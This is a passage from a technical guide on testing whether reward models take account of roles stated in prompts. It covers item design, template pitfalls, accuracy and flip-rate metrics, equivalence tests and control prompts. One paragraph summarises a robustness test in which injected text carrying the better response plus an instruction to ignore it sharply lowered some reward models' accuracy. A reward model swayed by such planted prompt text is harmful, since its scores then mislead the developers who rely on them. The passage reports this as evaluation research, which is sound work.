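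To check the labels, Pitis and colleagues judged 100 items from each version themselves, with the expected answers hidden and the responses in random order. They agreed with the label on 97 percent of the criteria items (95 percent confidence interval 93.7 to 100) and 95 percent of the scenario items (90.7 to 99.3). This is good evidence that the context determines the answer, but weaker evidence about the public's preferences, because the judges had designed the dataset and the context often makes clear what to look for. Pitis and colleagues say they aimed for valid labels even if that made the items rather easy.

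### Why accuracy should be near 50 percent without the role

Without the role text, the two halves of a reversal pair are identical. A reward model that prefers A to B will then be right for the employee and wrong for the administrator, and the reverse if it prefers B. Either way, it gets exactly half the answers right (ties aside), however capable it is. Any accuracy above 50 percent when the role is present must therefore come from the role text.

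The nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested on RPR scored between 49.4 and 52.3 percent without the context. Every model would have scored exactly 50 percent if both halves of every pair had been scored, so the small differences from 50 suggest that only one half of each pair was. With 1,000 items, the standard error from chance alone would be 1.6 points.

Preference Bench lacks this safeguard. It contains 1,998 comparisons written by GPT-4, each with a criterion for judging the responses. In most of them, one response is evidently better whatever the criterion. When Pitis and colleagues withheld the criterion, the same nine models scored between 80 and 95 percent, and supplying it changed their accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.2 points. A reward model that scores 91 percent with the criterion could therefore have got almost the same score without reading it, so a developer can't conclude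 from that score alone that the model used the context well.

A test can have the same weakness even when every item states a role. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models judge role-play, with system prompts that begin, for example, "You are Harry Potter". Each item has one role and two responses, and three annotators settle disagreements by majority vote. The benchmark includes a pair only if the chosen response is better in at least one respect and worse in none. That is a reasonable way to find the better reply, but it favors pairs in which one response is better all round. Since the role stays the same within each item, a reward model could pick many of the chosen responses on general quality. Running the items again without the system prompt would show how many it can pick without knowing the role.

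Testers should measure the baseline rather than assume it. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) test whether reward models can follow a profile of a user's values and preferred style. They balanced the items so that accuracy without a profile should be at chance, but their best reward model scored 42 percent without one. If the profiles had favored each response in every pair equally often, any fixed ranking would have scored exactly 50 percent, so the balance was probably incomplete. In that case, comparing accuracy with a profile to 50 percent rather than 42 would understate how much the profile helped.

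An average of 50 percent can also hide items that are very hard to reverse. If a reward model scores A five points above B when no role is present, the administrator role has to move the margin by more than five points to change the winner. The tester should record each no-role margin along with the overall accuracy.

Lu and colleagues screen for part of this problem. They show a language model the request and the four replies three times, with no other context, and discard the item if the model picks the preference-following reply more than once. This removes items in which the model favors that reply without context, but not items in which it avoids that reply. In 1,056 of the 1,227 pairs they kept, the screening model never picked it. A tester with two responses should check whether either one is favored without context, using several models or human raters rather than the reward model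 under test.

### Starting from the responses

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built their items in the opposite order, writing the responses first and then a prompt to suit each one. They took 5,551 prompts from public test sets for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and filtered them down to 3,371. Language models then wrote four responses to each prompt in different styles. Each style combined five features (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. Any two of the four styles had to differ by at least eight steps out of a possible twenty, summed across the five features.

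Next, a language model read all four responses and wrote a tailored prompt for each, meant to make that response the best choice. Each tailored prompt was then paraphrased twice, so each item has four responses and twelve prompts. After quality control, 1,097 items remained.

This design is balanced in the same way as a reversal pair. Each response is right for a quarter of the prompts, so a reward model that ranked the four responses identically under every prompt would get exactly half of the two-way comparisons right and would pick the best of the four a quarter of the time.

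One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". One tailored prompt comes from someone preparing legal documents, and another from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. These details are close to role information as defined here, since the first describes the user's work and the second an audience. But the rest of the request changes too. The workshop prompt asks for examples and the potential consequences of the crime, and the response written for it never mentions consequences. If a reward model ranks that response low, the omission may be the reason.

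Two language models graded the responses and the prompts, and a third settled their disagreements. An item's four prompts needed average scores of at least 7 out of 10 for quality, for how strongly they favored the intended response and for how well they matched its content, so one weak prompt could pass with three strong ones. Zhou and Li also inspected a random fifth of the items by hand. They acknowledge that models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and that people might have written them differently.

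### Items that should reverse and items that should not

A test also needs invariant pairs, because otherwise a model could pass by changing its preference whenever the role changed.

The most useful of these include a false response in the style that one role favors. In the biopsy item, P could compete with "Benign prostatic tissue, 12/12 cores. No malignancy." This is fluent clinical shorthand, but it's false because two of the samples contain cancer. P should win with both the patient and the oncologist. If the oncologist role makes the false response win, the reward model is favoring a tone that matches the job title over the truth.

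For some swaps, either ranking is acceptable. If the tester replaces the patient with the patient's daughter, who is a nurse, sensible people could choose P or T. The tester can still record the scores but shouldn't count such items toward accuracy. Labeling them "no change expected" would mark a defensible shift as an error.

Some swaps should narrow the gap between two responses' scores without determining which response should score higher. When the user changes from a patient to a medical student, T's score should rise relative to P's, but it's unclear whether T should then score higher than P. The role-by-response contrast can score such an item because it needs only an expected direction of change.

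### An item for each kind of role information

| What changes | Request | First role, and the response it favors | Second role, and the response it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's role | "Can you help with this sentence? 'The results was surprising.'" | "You are a copy editor." → "The results were surprising." | "You are a writing tutor." → "Find the subject first. Is it singular or plural, and does the verb match?" |
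| The user's role | "What does 'disk quota exceeded' mean?" | "The user is an office employee." → A | "The user is the system administrator." → B |
| The audience | "Write a message asking for one more week to send the documents." | "A court clerk will read this." → "I am writing to request one additional week to submit the documents." | "The user's brother will read this." → "Can I have another week for those documents? Sorry, it's been a crazy month!" |
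| The relationship | "Should we order from the cheaper supplier?" | "You report to the user." → "It would save 8 percent, but delivery takes three weeks longer. I'd accept that if the deadline can move." | "The user reports to you." → "Yes. Please place the order today and send me the confirmation." |

The copy editor's client wants a corrected sentence, while the tutor's pupil learns more from finding the mistake. Neither response contains an error, and the two role descriptions differ only in the job title.

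The court clerk example comes from *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots set aside a user's usual preferences when they are inappropriate. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat shouldn't find them in a letter asking a court for more time. *BenchPreS* labels each preference separately for each recipient and task. In a message to a tax agent, for instance, bold type is fine but a humorous tone isn't. Considering each feature separately can also help item-writers. If the formal draft were also the only one with bold type, a reward model's choice between the drafts might have nothing to do with formality.

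In the relationship item, the two role texts use nearly the same words in a different order, so a reward model that responds only to which words are present will struggle to tell them apart. But this is the most debatable of the four items, and the raters might well reject it, because many people would want a manager to explain a decision and some would object to an AI giving orders at all.

### Naming the features or only the role

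"Be technical" and "The user is an oncologist" can favor the same response, but only the second tests whether the reward model can infer that oncologists usually want technical language. System prompts often identify the user without specifying how to respond, so a model that needs an explicit instruction will fail in ordinary use.

One version of RPR gives a criterion that names the desired feature, and the other gives a scenario that is meant to suggest the feature without stating it. All nine models scored lower on the scenarios. But the scenarios still reveal much of the criterion. In the one about the nutrition class, the student wants an argument "backed by credible nutritional information and historical context", which nearly repeats the criterion. A reward model could get this right by matching words, even if it had learned nothing about what nutrition teachers expect.

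Zhou and Li told their prompt-writing model not to use explicit style labels such as "formal" or "concise". Yet in the armed-robbery item, the legal prompt asks for a "precise, objective definition" and another prompt asks for no legal jargon. Language models tend to explain themselves when they write scenarios, so banning a few words won't prevent this.

One check is to delete the job title and ask raters to choose again. They should be unable to choose when the context is only "The user is a ____". If they can still pick the expected response, as they might with "The user is a ____ who needs a precise definition", their choice doesn't depend on the title.

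Writing each item in both forms helps show why a reward model fails. If it prefers B after "Give administrator-level instructions" but not after "The user is the system administrator", it can follow the system prompt but doesn't connect the role with the response it calls for. If it fails with both, it may be ignoring the system prompt, or the responses may not differ as their writer intended. Accuracy with the explicit form is also a rough upper limit on the accuracy to expect from the role alone. Ghate and colleagues use such a limit. Their best models were right more than 99 percent of the time when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, and less than 75 percent when it contained the user's full profile. Some of that 99 percent is due to selection, because they kept only conversations where GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, chose perfectly from the relevant preferences alone.

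### When people dispute the norm

Each expected answer depends on a debatable claim about what people in a given role should get. Some oncologists might prefer P at the end of a long day, and some patients want the Gleason score so that they can look it up. If a reward model scores P higher for both readers, the tester records a failure, but the model may have learned a defensible standard on which plain language is best for everyone. A model that ignored roles completely would produce the same scores on this item.

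Items that rest on unrelated norms can help distinguish the two. A general belief in plain language doesn't explain why a reward model scores a response higher when it tells an administrator to ask IT for help, or when it is a message to a court clerk about a crazy month. The more of these norms a model fails, the harder it is to explain all the failures with one reasonable view.

Rater agreement is the usual defense of an expected answer, and it works best when the raters hold the role in question. If nine out of ten oncologists choose T, a reward model that scores P higher for them contradicts most oncologists' choice, not just the test author's. The published checks fall short of this. Pitis and colleagues judged their own items, and Lu and colleagues relied on two annotators, who had to imagine each user's situation. Even high agreement among real oncologists would show only that a norm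 is common among the people asked, since oncologists in another country might have other habits.

Another reply is to exclude the disputed items. Yoon and colleagues concede that borderline cases are subjective, and they keep only recipients, tasks and preferences for which the right answer is clear, dropping cases where judgments might vary between societies or cultures. The remaining items are easy to defend, since hardly anyone favors emojis in a letter to a court. But they are also more conventional than many real requests, so a reward model could pass them all and still do badly where people's expectations differ. A tester who excludes items should report how many and why.

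Reporting results by norm keeps more of the information, and the tester can use the recorded reasons to group the items. A reward model might pass 18 of 20 items that depend on what the user is able to do, 19 of 20 that depend on formality toward officials, and 9 of 20 that depend on technical language for experts. Someone who rejects the norm about technical language can disregard that result and keep the other two. Small groups give imprecise results, though. For 9 out of 20, or 45 percent, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

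Norms with a practical basis are easier to defend than norms of taste. In the disk-quota item, an employee without the necessary rights cannot follow the instructions in B, so the expected answer doesn't depend on how administrators like to be addressed. A test can base its main result on items like this and report items about tone separately.

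## Running the test and calculating the result

If the software drops the role text before it reaches the reward model, responses get the same scores whether the stated role is patient or oncologist, and the tester will conclude that the model ignores roles. The only clue in the results is that the scores match to the last digit on every item. A model that receives the role but is barely affected by it usually gives slightly different scores. The tester should check that the role text is in the model's input before looking at any results.

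### Checking that the role text arrives

A chat template is a small program that joins the messages into one string, adding role tags and other markers around them. Formats can differ even between models built from the same base model. *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's software library documentation, shows how to run the template and decode the resulting tokens back into text.

For the biopsy item, the decoded text should contain the role sentence once, then the request, then the whole response. After reading a few examples, the tester can use a script to confirm that the two versions of every item are identical except for the role sentence.

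In Google's Gemma models, the right place for the role depends on the version. Versions up to Gemma 3 have a user turn and a model turn but no system turn, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put system instructions in the first user message. A separate system message can cause an error. The forum user sbhctashi, in a post titled *Error*, got the message "System role not supported" when applying a template to Gemma 2. In a thread started by wnma3mz, *tokenizer chat_template has no role system*, a member of the Gemma team explained that they had left out system instructions to simplify their own pipeline. Gemma 4 does have a system turn, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

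Reward models usually keep the chat template of the language model they started from. For example, a Skywork reward model that ranked first in October 2024 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, was built from Gemma 2, whose template doesn't support system messages. Anyone testing that model would probably have to state the roles in the user's message.

A template that silently discards text is worse than one that raises an error, because the test keeps running. In *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a forum thread about vLLM (software for running language models), a user who supplied several system messages apparently lost some of them this way. Copies of a model can also come with different templates. The thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* describes a downloaded copy of Gemma 4 whose template was much shorter than the one on the model's web page.

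If the developer supplies no system message, the chat template for Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, adds a default one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Its successor, Qwen3, has no default (Hugging Face, *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, 2025). A no-role baseline for a reward model with the Qwen2.5 template would therefore still state a role for the AI, and the default text would disappear once the tester supplied a system message. The tester can avoid this by writing the default text into every condition and adding the role after it.

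Software may also cut long inputs to a maximum length, which removes the system prompt first if it cuts from the left, or the end of the response if it cuts from the right. The limit can be fairly low. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, cut inputs to 2,048 tokens when they trained their own reward models. The documentation of verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models, describes a safer default of reporting an error when a prompt is too long. The library also allows the reward model to use a different template from the language model being trained, in which case a role could reach the language model but not the reward model.

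Hugging Face warns that formatting the text first and converting it to tokens later can duplicate the special markers, which hurts performance. The software can also append a marker that opens a new assistant turn. This helps when a model is about to write a reply, but the marker should be off when the response is complete, because a reward model computes its score at the last token.

A good final check is to reproduce a published result. Before their main analysis, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran seven models on RewardBench or its successor. The models' accuracies came within 1.0 point of the published figures in all twelve comparisons.

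Numerical precision also matters if the contrasts are small. Many reward models run in bfloat16, a compact number format that can represent only multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16. Skywork's example scores include 13.6875 and −9.1875, both multiples of 1/16. With scores of that size, a contrast of 0.05 on a single item is impossible, though rounding errors mostly average out over many items. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models in a more precise format on a different type of GPU, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

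### System prompt or user's message

The effect of a stated role can depend on where it appears in the prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, gave six commercial language models demographic information about their audience, for example that the user was a Christian. They put this information in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's message in others. The models then described various groups of people or ranked them to allocate resources. Across all six models, descriptions were more negatively biased when the information was in the system prompt, and rankings could also differ more from those produced without the information.

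These were language models writing text, and the contexts were demographic rather than professional, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to reward models. The effect is still a good reason to test both placements. The tester can run every item twice, once with "The user is an oncologist." in the system prompt and once with the same sentence at the top of the user's message. Subtracting one contrast from the other for each item shows whether placement matters. "I'm an oncologist" would sound more natural in a user's message, but the tester should try it in a separate run because it changes the wording as well as the placement.

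If a role affects the scores only when it is stated in the user's message, a developer who states roles in the system prompt will get scores that don't reflect them. Averaging the results over the two placements would hide this.

### Accuracy under each role and under both

Suppose a test has 100 reversal pairs. The reward model makes two choices for each pair, one under each role, so it makes 200 choices. Per-role accuracy is the share of those choices that are right. The tester should also report it separately for each role. Joint accuracy is the share of the 100 pairs on which the reward model is right under both roles.

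The second figure can be much lower than the first. Let $J$ be the share of pairs with both choices right, $S$ the share with exactly one right, and $Z$ the share with neither right. These add up to 1, and per-role accuracy is

$$a = J + \tfrac{1}{2}S.$$

For a given $a$, joint accuracy is highest when no pair is half right. Then $S = 0$ and $J = a$. It is lowest when every error falls on a different pair, so that $Z = 0$ and $S = 1 - J$. Substituting gives $a = (1+J)/2$, or $J = 2a - 1$. For any $a$ of at least 0.5, therefore,

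$$2a - 1 \le J \le a.$$

If a reward model's accuracy averages 77 percent across two roles, its joint accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right for both roles, can be anywhere from 54 to 77 percent. Knowing the accuracy for each role can narrow this range, because joint accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two. If the model is right 95 percent of the time for office employees and 59 percent for system administrators, the average is still 77 percent, but joint accuracy must be between 54 and 59 percent.

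The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred response changes with the role. On reversal pairs, ties aside, a flip means that both choices are right or both are wrong, so the flip rate equals $J + Z$. Here are five invented reward models, each tested on 100 reversal pairs:

| Reward model | Both right | One right | Neither right | Per-role accuracy | Joint accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
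| Ignores the role | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Often keeps its default choice | 54 | 46 | 0 | 77% | 54% | 54% |
| Always switches, sometimes the wrong way | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| Always switches the wrong way | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Joint accuracy separates the first two models, and the third from the fourth, which per-role accuracy can't do. But it is 0 percent both for a model that ignores roles and for a model that gets every role backwards. The flip rate separates those two but doesn't show whether a flip was correct. Any flip on an invariant pair is an error, so a tester should report the flip rate for invariant pairs separately from the rate for the other pairs. The tester should also state the denominator, because some studies might count flips only among the items that a model first got right.

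A test with one role per item can't provide joint accuracy. Ding and colleagues score their role-play benchmark by ordinary accuracy, the share of items on which the chosen response beats the rejected one. Their procedure for language models that act as judges is still useful. They ask the judge to choose between two responses, repeat the question with the order reversed, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. They also have the judge score the responses from 0 to 9, and they report whichever method gives the higher accuracy. It would be better to fix one method beforehand in a context-swap test, because choosing the higher result slightly favors judges.

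Judges can also provide a margin. Wu and colleagues used the probabilities that a judge assigns to the symbols for the two responses. The logarithm of one probability minus the logarithm of the other behaves like a difference in scores, and the tester can average it over both orders of the responses. For judges that give ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the expected digit, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probability for each. They could not do this for two commercial judges, so they averaged ten sampled ratings.

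### The size of the contrast

All these percentages depend on which response wins, not on the size of the margin. A reward model could move every margin in the right direction and still have a joint accuracy of zero if no move was large enough to change the winner. The mean contrast includes these smaller shifts. To calculate it, the tester takes the role-by-response contrast derived earlier for each item, with the sign set so that the expected direction is positive, and averages over the items. However, ten items with very large contrasts can produce a fairly high mean even if the role has no effect on the margins for the other 190.

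The contrast is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's scores. Skywork gives example scores from two of its reward models for the same two answers to an arithmetic problem, one correct and one wrong. The model with 27 billion parameters scores them 0.5625 and −8.5, a margin of about 9.1. The model with 8 billion parameters scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875, a margin of about 22.9. A contrast of 1.4 would be 15 percent of the first margin and 6 percent of the second.

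It is safer to measure each model's scale than to rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which in principle gives both margins the same meaning by converting them into odds. Under that formula, a margin of 22.9 implies odds of more than eight billion to one, which no feasible number of human comparisons could have established. To measure the scale, the tester can collect perhaps 50 pairs of one plainly good and one plainly bad response, score them under the same roles, and take the median margin. Dividing the mean contrast by that median makes results from different reward models roughly comparable.

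The ratio depends on how bad the bad responses are. If they are gibberish, the median margin will be very large and any role effect will look small by comparison. The tester should therefore use the same reference pairs for every model and publish them. Even a small ratio can matter in practice, because two good responses often score close together.

### Rewordings as a noise floor

Some of the change in preferences after a role swap may come from the wording rather than the role. "The user is an oncologist." and "You are talking to an oncologist." describe the same reader, so any change in preference between them is noise. To measure this noise, the tester can write four wordings that fit every role, score all the items with each, and compare how often preferences flip between wordings with how often they flip between roles. If rewording the role flips 12 percent of preferences and changing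 it flips 14 percent, the role has almost no effect beyond that of the wording.

The wordings should be as varied as those that developers use. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways of assigning a demographic persona to a language model. Each combines a framing, such as "You are a..." or an imitation interview, with a way of conveying the demographic group, which can be a plain description, a structured list of attributes, or just a name such as "Ms. Garcia". A name doesn't convey a role as well as a job title does, but the framings can easily be adapted to roles.

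The noise can be large. Wu and colleagues altered items from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then rescored them with ten leading reward models. Adding a random Twitter handle lowered the accuracy of Skywork's smaller model only from 92 to 90 percent, but paraphrasing lowered it from 91 to 75 percent, even though the paraphrasing instructions asked for exactly the same meaning. Of the seven models that output scores, the one that did best on the original items was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes.

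Those figures are drops in accuracy, and the flip rate must be at least as large. For accuracy to fall from 91 to 75 percent, at least 16 percent of all preferences must have flipped from right to wrong. If the 9 percent that were wrong at first all became right, another 9 percent must have flipped from right to wrong to leave accuracy at 75 percent. The flip rate was therefore between 16 and 34 percent.

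Paraphrasing also rewrote the responses, which a context swap never does. Another change, which is closer to a role rewording, left the responses untouched and put the text of the better response before the request, followed by an instruction to ignore it. This lowered the score of Skywork's smaller model from 91 to 82 percent, and that of another reward model of about the same size from 87 to 44 percent. This is a harsher test than rewording one sentence about the reader, so the results show that irrelevant text in a prompt can change preferences, but not how often a reworded role would.

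The noise floor also depends on training. When Wu and colleagues penalized a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, the loss of accuracy on one difficult group of items fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the unaltered items also fell, from 70.6 to 66.4 percent. They paraphrased only the responses because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early experiments.

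### Showing that the role makes little difference

Suppose a test of 200 reversal pairs gives a mean contrast of 0.05, and the contrasts have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the mean, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of items to another, is

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.106.$$

The 90 percent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about −0.12 to 0.22. It includes zero, so an ordinary significance test detects no effect of the role (p = 0.64).

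A non-significant result alone does not show that the reward model is insensitive to roles. With only 20 items and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.6, which would also be non-significant but compatible with a substantial effect.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful version of the ordinary approach. It applies changes such as typos to a set of items and calculates how far the model's predicted probability of preferring the better response falls on each item. If the change had no systematic effect, each of these differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips their signs at random many times and counts how often the resulting average drop is at least as large as the real one. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the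 user has chosen.

That rule protects against overstating tiny effects. But a model can also avoid failing because the sample was too small to detect a problem. Claiming that a model is insensitive therefore requires evidence of insensitivity, not just a failure to detect a problem.

Equivalence testing can show that the average contrast is negligible. Before scoring, the tester chooses a tolerance, the largest average contrast that would be too small to matter. The tester then assumes that the true mean lies outside the tolerance, and rejects that assumption only if two one-sided tests, one for each limit, are both significant at the 5 percent level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

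With a tolerance of 0.3, the example passes. The interval from −0.12 to 0.22 lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the two tests give p-values of about 0.01 and less than 0.001. The tester can call the reward model practically insensitive to these roles on average. With a tolerance of 0.1, the test is too imprecise for the example to pass. The interval extends beyond the tolerance at both ends, and the p-values are 0.32 and 0.08. The tester hasn't shown that the role matters either, because the interval includes zero.

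The test would need many items to be precise enough. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would need about 610 to pass even if the observed mean were exactly zero, and about 1,900 to have an 80 percent chance of passing if the true mean were zero.

The conclusion therefore depends on the tolerance, and a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. One defensible choice is a fraction of the typical good-versus-bad margin, such as 10 percent, which gives a tolerance of 0.3 if the margin is 3. Someone who plans to use the reward model to choose between very similar responses would want a smaller tolerance.

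### Resampling whole items

The standard error above uses a sample size of 200, the number of items, though the test may have produced far more scores. Two roles, two responses and four wordings give 16 scores per item, or 3,200 in all. Scores for the same item tend to be correlated because they share a request and a pair of responses, so another wording adds much less information than another item.

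A tester who divided 1.5 by the square root of 3,200 would be counting the same items 16 times. That would give a standard error of 0.027 and an interval from about 0.01 to 0.09, so the reward model would pass even with a tolerance of 0.1. It would also lower the p-value for an effect of the role from 0.64 to 0.06, just short of significance.

Bootstrapping avoids this mistake if it resamples whole items. The tester first averages each item's contrast over the four wordings. A program then draws 200 items at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, keeps all of each item's scores together, and recalculates every measure. After several thousand rounds, the middle 90 percent of each measure's results is its interval. This works for joint accuracy and flip rates as well as for the mean contrast. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resampled by prompt in this way and repeated their entire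 selection of responses within each round.

Items that share a pair of roles may not be independent. If the 200 items use only ten pairs of roles, twenty of them might contrast a patient with an oncologist, and a reward model that has learned nothing about oncologists could fail all twenty for that reason. To draw conclusions about roles in general, the tester should resample the ten role pairs instead of the items, which usually makes the intervals much wider.

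### Effects that cancel out

Individual contrasts can be large even when their mean is only 0.05. Suppose that 100 items have a contrast of +1.5 and the other 100 have −1.4. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 1.45, so the summary is almost the same as in the worked example. This reward model responds strongly to every role, but in the wrong direction for half of the items.

Even without such a neat split, the contrasts in the worked example vary widely. If they follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of the items have a contrast beyond 0.3 in either direction. The model passed the equivalence test because the test concerns only the average contrast.

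To help explain the spread, the tester can calculate the same kind of contrast between two wordings of one role, where the true effect should be zero. If those contrasts also have a standard deviation of about 1.5, noise is enough to explain the variation between items. If their standard deviation is only 0.4, the roles have real effects that differ from item to item and cancel out on average.

Breaking the results down by role pair, or by the norm behind the expected answer, can show where the effects go in opposite directions. A reward model might favor technical answers for oncologists, as intended, but also for dentists' patients. The more groups the tester checks, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. With twenty groups and no real effects, a 5 percent significance level produces one false positive on average. Zang and colleagues faced this problem because they tested ten kinds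 of change, so they used a variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

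## Controls for scores that move for the wrong reason

A reward model can prefer P for the patient and T for the oncologist without taking into account who the reader is. For example, it might favor clinical shorthand whenever the word "oncologist" appears in the prompt. Its preference would reverse between the two contexts and the role-by-response contrast would be positive, so the item would count as a success on every measure described so far. But the model would also favor T for a patient who mentions their oncologist.

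Control prompts can expose this. Each one shares some feature with the oncologist prompt but leaves the patient as the reader.

### Six controls for the biopsy item

Suppose P leads by 0.7 when the system prompt is "The user is the patient" and trails by 0.7 when it is "The user is the patient's oncologist." The patient is still the reader in all six prompts below, so P should keep a lead of about 0.7.

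| Rival explanation | System prompt for the control | What it means if P loses much of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the response share words | "The user is the patient. The file is called adenocarcinoma_cores.pdf." | The model matches words in the prompt with words in T |
| The role belongs to someone else | "The user is the oncologist's patient." | The model reacts to "oncologist" without working out who that is |
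| The prompt negates the role | "The user is the patient, not the oncologist." | The model overlooks "not" |
| The role is irrelevant | "The user is the patient and works as an accountant." | Any stated profession makes the model favor technical language |
| The prompt is longer | "The user is the patient. The report arrived in the post on Tuesday." | Longer prompts favor T |
| The prompt and the responses don't fit together | "The user is the patient. The recipe needs two eggs." | Any out-of-place text brings the two scores closer together |

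"The user is the oncologist's patient" is the most useful of the six controls because it has almost the same words as the oncologist prompt, in a different order. If P keeps its lead with this prompt, neither the vocabulary nor the length of the oncologist prompt can explain the reversal.

The tester can express each result as a share of the original effect, where $m$ is P's margin over T:

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{patient}} - m_{\text{control}}}{m_{\text{patient}} - m_{\text{oncologist}}}$$

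If P trails by 0.4 under the control, the share is 1.1 ÷ 1.4, or 79 percent, and most of the apparent role effect comes from something other than the reader. If P leads by 0.6, the share is 7 percent, which rewording the role could easily produce. The tester should average the margins over many items before dividing, because the ratio is unstable when the contrast is close to zero.

The recipe control has to be interpreted differently because out-of-place text may bring all the scores closer together, which shrinks P's lead but can't put T ahead. If P's lead fell to 0.2, the share would be 36 percent, and part of the oncologist prompt's effect might come from the same narrowing.

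Another set of controls should keep the oncologist as the reader, for example "The user is the oncologist. The patient is in the waiting room." T should score higher than P in these cases. Without these controls, a reward model could pass all six controls by preferring P whenever the system prompt is at all unusual.

Controls are easy to get wrong. "The user is not an oncologist" is a poor negation because the user could be a surgeon, who would also want T. A patient who works as a pathologist might also want T, so a control that needs an irrelevant profession shouldn't use that one. Raters should check the controls the same way they check the main items.

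Prompt length deserves more attention when a role description is a paragraph long. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 prompts at their median length and compared the average scores of the responses. All 17 models they tested gave lower averages on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. Some of that gap must come from the responses, since substantial differences remained when one generic instruction replaced every prompt. A shift common to all responses cancels in the contrast, so length is a bigger problem when scoring a single response under two roles.

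### Substituting other prompts

*Poolwise* offers a ready-made set of controls. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took finished responses and scored them again under substitute prompts. Their substitutes replace the whole prompt, but a tester can apply most of the scheme to the role text alone:

| Condition | What *Poolwise* does | Version for a role test |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | Scores each response under one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." | Score both responses without the role or the request |
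| Prompt only | Scores the same polite non-answer under every prompt | Score that non-answer under each role |
| Random transplant | Scores each response under four other prompts drawn at random | Use role texts from unrelated items |
| Nearest transplant | Uses the four prompts most similar in wording or meaning | Use a similar-sounding role, such as "oncology receptionist" |
| Length-matched transplant | Uses four random prompts within 10 percent of the original's length | Use unrelated sentences as long as the role text |
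| Related task | Uses three prompts on a related subject that ask for something else | Keep the role and change the request |
| Paraphrase | Uses three rewordings of the original prompt | Reword the role |

None of these conditions negates a role or gives it to someone else, so the tester must still write those two controls by hand.

Replacing a response's prompt with a random one lowered its score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations across six open reward models. Between 88 and 99 percent of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four substitutes, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Substituting a related task lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Substituting a prompt that asked for only part of the original task, or for the task and something more, lowered them by 0.7 to 1.3. The penalty shrinks as the substitute gets closer to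 the original, and a role swap usually changes the prompt less than any of these substitutes do.

A reward model's skill at matching responses to prompts can look like a role effect. If the tester generates P by telling a language model that the user is the patient, and T by telling it that the user is the oncologist, each response may carry traces of its prompt, perhaps a repeated phrase or a greeting that suits the reader. A reward model that matched those traces to the stated role would reverse its preference correctly without taking account of what oncologists need. One precaution is to have somebody write both responses without seeing the role texts. Another is to test the role of oncology receptionist, which shares most of the oncologist's vocabulary but would usually call for P.

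A response's score can also fall because the substitute prompt's offset lowers the score of every response, rather than because the response is a poor match. The polite non-answer ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.") checks for this because it suits every prompt about equally. With random substitutes, the original prompt gave it the highest score 19 to 21 percent of the time, almost exactly the chance rate. With related tasks, where chance is 25 percent, five of seven models stayed near that rate. The other two scored it highest under the original prompt 43 and 47 percent of the time, so part of their related-task penalty does not depend on the response.

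In the same experiments, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and a second model judged that only 90 percent of them preserved the task, so automatic paraphrases need checking before they serve as a noise floor. Deleting the end-of-text marker also reduced the random-transplant penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models that use one, so an unusually small penalty can be a sign of a formatting mistake.

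### The same answer after a change of race or gender

Demir and colleagues found that a reward model favors responses written for the prompt they are scored with. Their contexts are demographic descriptions ("I'm a black person") rather than roles in the strict sense, and they chose requests whose answers should not depend on race or gender.

A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, then scored each response under its original prompt and under a version with the other race or gender. To keep the text identical in both cases, the test included only responses without words such as "she", "father" or "black" that would have to change with the prompt.

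| | Race (white minus black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Share of comparisons with a higher score under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average for responses written under the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average for responses written under the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

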